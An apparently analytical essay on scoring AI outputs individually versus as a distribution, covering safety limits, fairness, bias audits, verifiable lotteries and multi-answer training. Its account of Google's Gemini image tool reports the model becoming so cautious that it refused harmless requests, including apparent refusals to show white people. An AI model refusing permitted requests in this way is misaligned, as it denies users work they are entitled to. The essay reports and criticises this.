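Suppose a thousand people ask a model for the highest safe daily dose of a medicine. It answers 990 of them correctly and gives the other ten a dose that would harm them. The correct answers don't help those ten people. A distributional target has no use here because every answer should be right, and a pharmacist can check each answer without knowing the rest.

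Maximising average reward can favour a policy that occasionally gives dangerous answers over one that never does. Suppose a plain, correct answer earns 1, a correct and beautifully explained one earns 1.2, and a dangerous one earns −10. A policy that explains beautifully 99% of the time and gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time scores 1.188 − 0.1 = 1.088, which beats the 1 that a plain and always correct policy earns. A penalty above 18.8 reverses this ranking, but under any finite penalty, better explanations can still outweigh a small enough rate of dangerous answers. Someone who rejects any such trade-off wants a limit that every output must meet, which is the "safety first" kind of ranking that no single number can represent.

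Average test scores can hide the same problem, since a patient who asks a model once could get its worst answer. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) tested models on 60 clinical cases ten times each and looked at the worst of the ten answers. By that measure, the score of MedGPT, a specialised medical model, fell by about a third, and those of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two-thirds.

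### Like cases and like answers

A second argument for judging each output on its own is that people with similar claims should be treated alike. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) lists cases in which everyone should get the same information: new employees asking about company policy, customers asking what a warranty covers, and clients who need a financial disclosure. Variation among these answers is a fault. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) measures a related fault, which is how often two wordings of the same complaint lead to different decisions about money.

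However, whether like cases are treated alike depends on how outputs compare with each other, so rewarding each output on its own does not always ensure it. Suppose a company could reasonably pay either £50 or £60 for a late delivery. Always paying £50 and always paying £60 are equally good policies, but tossing a coin for each customer is worse, because identical complaints then get different sums. By the coin-toss test, no fixed rewards for the two payments can produce this ranking. The company can solve this with a rule, such as £50 for every late delivery. Each reply is then right or wrong on its own, so an output-level reward is enough.

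A consistent model can still be unfair. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) examined models that grade call-centre workers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no run-to-run instability, but its judgements flipped in 10.57% of cases when details that should not matter changed. DeepSeek-R1's judgements flipped in 10.88% of such cases, but it also had run-to-run instability in 9% of cases, so much of its inconsistency may have been noise.

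The argument changes when a resource is scarce, because two patients cannot both have the last kidney in the way that everyone can have the same warranty answer. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* follows Broome in holding that the losing patient's claim persists after the decision, whereas a calculation of total benefit gives it no further weight. When claims are equal, the best available form of equal treatment is an equal chance. When they differ, the paper proposes chances in proportion to their strength, so claims of 0.6 and 0.3 would give chances of two-thirds and one-third.

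### Acceptable outputs in an unacceptable pattern

If a model makes every engineer in its stories a man and every nurse a woman, readers get a stereotype that no single story contains, even when each story is free of errors. A reward that scores each story on its own cannot prevent this, for the same reason that it cannot ensure equal chances at the clinic.

Google faced both sides of this problem in February 2024. It had tuned the image generator in its Gemini app to show a range of people. Writing for the company in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Users then found pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) also reported apparent refusals to show white people. Google paused the feature on 22 February (Morris,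 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*).

Raghavan identified two mistakes. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Aiming for a range was reasonable when a request left ethnicity open, as with football players, because the mix across pictures matters there. Google's system also aimed for a range when the request specified ethnicity, as in "a white veterinarian with a dog", where each picture is either right or wrong.

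Later models still have strong defaults. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 images from prompts such as "a person". Software classified over 96% of the people shown as white. It classified 93.7% of the people generated by Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as women and 70.6% of those generated by OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men. The OpenAI model produced men 99% of the time for "a human being" but women 72.5% of the time for "someone".

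Newer models are not steadily better. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four generations of the image model Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. The share of men in the images went from 77.0% to 77.3%, then 81.0%, then 70.1%. Between 82% and 99% of the scientists were men, although women hold 48% of such jobs in the United States.

The overall share of women in a model's stories can also change while occupational stereotypes persist. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, collected 9,600 stories from four training stages of Olmo 3, using prompts that gave a worker's occupation but no gender. Each stage raised the odds of a female character, and by the last stage the odds were 3.14 times those of the base model, enough to turn an even split into 76% women. Yet carpenters and mechanics remained by far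 the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely. A model could meet a target for all stories together and still show this pattern, so a designer who cares about stereotypes needs a target for each occupation.

### Training a model to vary across repeated prompts

Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, set such targets for 39 occupations. Their model first produces a marker for an attribute, such as "male" or "female", and then writes a response that matches it. One part of the training loss moves the marker's probabilities towards the target shares, and another makes responses that match their marker more likely and the alternatives less likely.

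The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. Error is the average gap between the target share and the share in 100 outputs. With two genders and an even target, an error of 0.5 means every output has the same gender.

| Method | Short answers, even gender split | Short answers, average of six tests | Stories, even gender split |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.308 | 0.267 | 0.34 |
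| Imitating examples in the target proportions | 0.080 | 0.135 | 0.34 |
| DPO | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.31 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 0.046 | 0.085 | 0.34 |

For short answers, the method brought the split to within about five percentage points of even, on average. It also worked on occupations outside the training data, and accuracy on school mathematics barely changed (81.4% before, 81.1% after).

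DPO collapsed to one gender in all four models tested. The collapse went further than the objective required, because when the training pairs favour each gender equally often, the optimum under the KL penalty keeps the starting model's proportions. The result therefore does not confirm that preference training always seeks a single best response, as Jiang and colleagues take it to.

The failure on stories is more serious because stereotyping is mainly a concern in stories and pictures. None of the methods did much to even out the characters' genders. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's learned associations between jobs and genders are harder to override in longer texts. Controlling a story's mood was easier, with the error falling from 0.30 to 0.13 in a smaller Qwen model. So a designer can have a clear distributional goal and a suitable objective but still lack a method that achieves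 the goal where it matters most.

### Asking again until the answer changes

If the clinic's assistant names each patient half the time, a receptionist who favours B can keep asking until it names B. Five attempts will produce at least one "B" about 97% of the time. Lotteries had this problem long before language models existed. *Distributed Random Process for a Large-Scale Peer-to-Peer Lottery* (2017) points out that, without public supervision, organisers can repeat a draw until they get the result they want.

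The remedy is to make one draw official. *Separate Random Number Generation from Correlated Sources* (2014) proposes a procedure for lotteries such as those for affordable housing in New York and car licence plates in Beijing. The organisers first announce which public source of unpredictable data they will use and the future period they will take it from. Afterwards they publish the data and the program that turned it into a list of winners, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

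A clinic could also use a verifiable random function. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) describes this as a function that only the holder of a secret key can compute, but whose output anyone with the matching public key can check. The software would feed in the appointment's reference number and get the same name however often the receptionist asked. Because the clinic holds the key, it would have to fix the reference number before running the function. Otherwise it could try several numbers and keep one that favoured B.

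Both remedies take the draw out of the model, as the software's coin toss did earlier, so an output-level reward is enough.

Repeated requests are harmless when variety is the goal. For example, someone who asks for a second poem wants a different one. Repeated requests are somewhat riskier with simulated surveys, because an analyst could rerun a survey until "yes" won, though publishing every run would expose this.

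### Who chooses the categories and shares?

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six leading language models 30 times each to invent a US chief executive. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Whether that is too many depends on the comparison. Women are 33.0% of actual chief executives and 49.8% of the population, and would be 50.0% under an equal split between two categories. We can't tell from the outputs which figure is the right target, or whether there should be one.

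Zheng and colleagues argue that whoever sets a target has to defend it. In their view, workforce figures are a suitable target only if the aim is to reproduce the workforce, since those figures also reflect discrimination and unequal access to training. They prefer the population of the place named in the prompt, with equal weight for each person. If each category gets equal weight instead, the shares depend on how the categories are divided. With two categories, each gets half, but splitting the second in two raises its members' share to two-thirds, although the population hasn't changed.

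The choice of target makes a large difference to the measured distance. Zheng and colleagues measured how far the race, religion and sexual orientation of characters in 51,840 outputs departed from population figures, on a scale from 0 to 1. The six models' overall distances ranged from 0.51 to 0.61. When the target was changed from population figures to equal shares for each category, the distance for a typical combination of place and role rose or fell by about 0.3 for the same outputs.

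One reply is to let users choose the target and record their choice. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system that does this for image models. The user selects a target, such as equal shares or national statistics. The software then writes prompts for each group in those proportions and saves the target with its sources, so others can compare it with the pictures. The system doesn't prevent a biased target, as Nizam and Davis acknowledge, but it does let people see the target and object to it.

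A model always produces some mix of outputs, so having no target does not avoid the problem. The 93.7% and 70.6% that Balestrio found are also shares, and nobody had to defend them in advance. The objection therefore works well against calling a target neutral, but less well against having one.

### How many outputs reveal a wrong proportion?

An auditor suspects that the clinic's assistant names A 60% of the time instead of 50%. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance. With the usual normal approximation, the number of separate replies needed is

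n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 reflects the risk of a false alarm, the 0.84 reflects the chance of detection, and the 0.1 is the gap between the two shares. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample size.

| True share of "A" | Replies needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 47 |
| 60% | About 194 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 51% | About 19,600 |

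Extreme policies are much easier to detect. An assistant that names A or B with equal probability has only a 1 in 32 chance of giving the same reply six times in a row, so one that always names A fails the test after six replies.

Published audits are often too small to detect moderate imbalances. Gupta and Brown made 100 images for each combination of occupation and model, which gives a margin of error of about 9.8 percentage points. In 16 of their 80 combinations, they could not tell the result from an even split.

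A developer needs little compute to generate 200 short replies. When the answer is a single word, the developer can read its probability directly from the model, as Jiang and colleagues did for gender. Rare errors also take many samples to find. If 1% of answers are dangerous, an auditor needs to sample 299 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous one.

A single dangerous answer is enough to prove that the model broke a rule about dangerous answers. But patient A can't use a single "B" to support a complaint, because it doesn't show whether A had a fair chance. A public record of the draw helps with this too, because A can check the one draw that mattered.

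### Putting the range inside one output

A model can avoid some of these difficulties by giving several answers at once. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write three different answers each time, using a reward that counts the valid answers in a response. In a second version, the model also states a confidence q for each answer, and the reward falls by the average of (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This encourages the model to state its confidence honestly. If an answer is right 40% of the time, its average penalty is 0.24 when the model states 0.4 and 0.6 when it states 1.

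The experiments used three tasks: listing possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and history, answering questions with some of the relevant text removed, and writing short programs. The comparison model learned to give one answer and was sampled three times. The table shows the version without stated confidences.

| Task | Correct answers per three, trained on one | Correct answers per three, trained on three | Accuracy of one answer, trained on one | Accuracy of first answer, trained on three |
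|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.79 | 50% | 42% |
| Questions with missing text | 0.17 | 0.27 | 19% | 19% |
| Programming | 0.98 | 1.35 | 29% | 49% |

The model trained on three answers found more correct answers in every task and wrote only 37% to 57% as much text, because it did not repeat its reasoning for each answer. But on diagnosis its first answer was correct less often, which matters if a doctor reads only that answer.

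Stated confidences can also be misleading. The model's confidence that at least one of its answers was correct was off by an average of only 2 percentage points for diagnosis, but by 44 for the questions with missing text. The model tended to make its confidences in the three answers add up to 100%, although fewer than 30% of its sets of answers contained the right one.

When one response contains the whole range of answers, the reward can score that response on its own, and a policy that writes the same three diagnoses every time can be optimal. The user gets variety without any randomness in the policy and gains nothing by asking again. This suits people who want information or ideas, such as a doctor considering which tests to order or a writer looking for plots. It also suits many contested questions, since a model can report that 60% of people prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea instead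 of sampling one answer.

An output of "A, 50%; B, 50%" cannot allocate an appointment between two patients, because somebody still has to draw one of them. A stated confidence also should not be used as the probability of choosing an answer. A doctor who thinks tuberculosis is 40% likely and pneumonia 30% likely has no reason to choose between them by flipping a weighted coin.

The method helps only partly with stereotypes. An app that shows four pictures at once can include different kinds of people, but a single story about one engineer can't show that variety.

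### Limits on each output, proportions among the rest

Designers can use both kinds of scoring by first choosing a set G of acceptable outputs and then applying a distributional goal F only to those. They then look for the policy π that maximises F(π) while giving no probability to anything outside G. At the clinic, G contains the names of patients who are eligible and still need the appointment, and F rewards equal chances among them. The lotteries over nearly fair allocations that Aziz and colleagues studied have the same form.

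This order would have prevented the disputed Gemini pictures. For a picture of a German soldier in 1943, G contains only images that fit the history, and any variety has to come from among those images. For a picture of football players, G is much larger. For a warranty question, G contains essentially one answer, so there is nothing to distribute.

Some limits should hold whatever the user asks for. If a user asks for help making a bomb, for example, OpenAI says its models should put hard safety boundaries ahead of the user's instruction. A distributional target should not override those boundaries either.

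Adding the two scores is weaker than setting a limit, because it lets enough variety make up for a bad output. Poly-EPO, which multiplies reward by diversity, has the same weakness and can favour some wrong answers. The counting method of Anschel and colleagues avoids this for single replies, because even the most common valid reply gets a higher reward than an invalid one.

A limit on individual outputs and a target for the distribution can still interfere with each other. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of stories about men and women, and a safety filter wrongly rejects 10% of the stories about men and 40% of those about women. Of the stories that pass, 60% are about men. Designers therefore have to measure proportions after the filter, and they would need about 200 stories to notice this imbalance.
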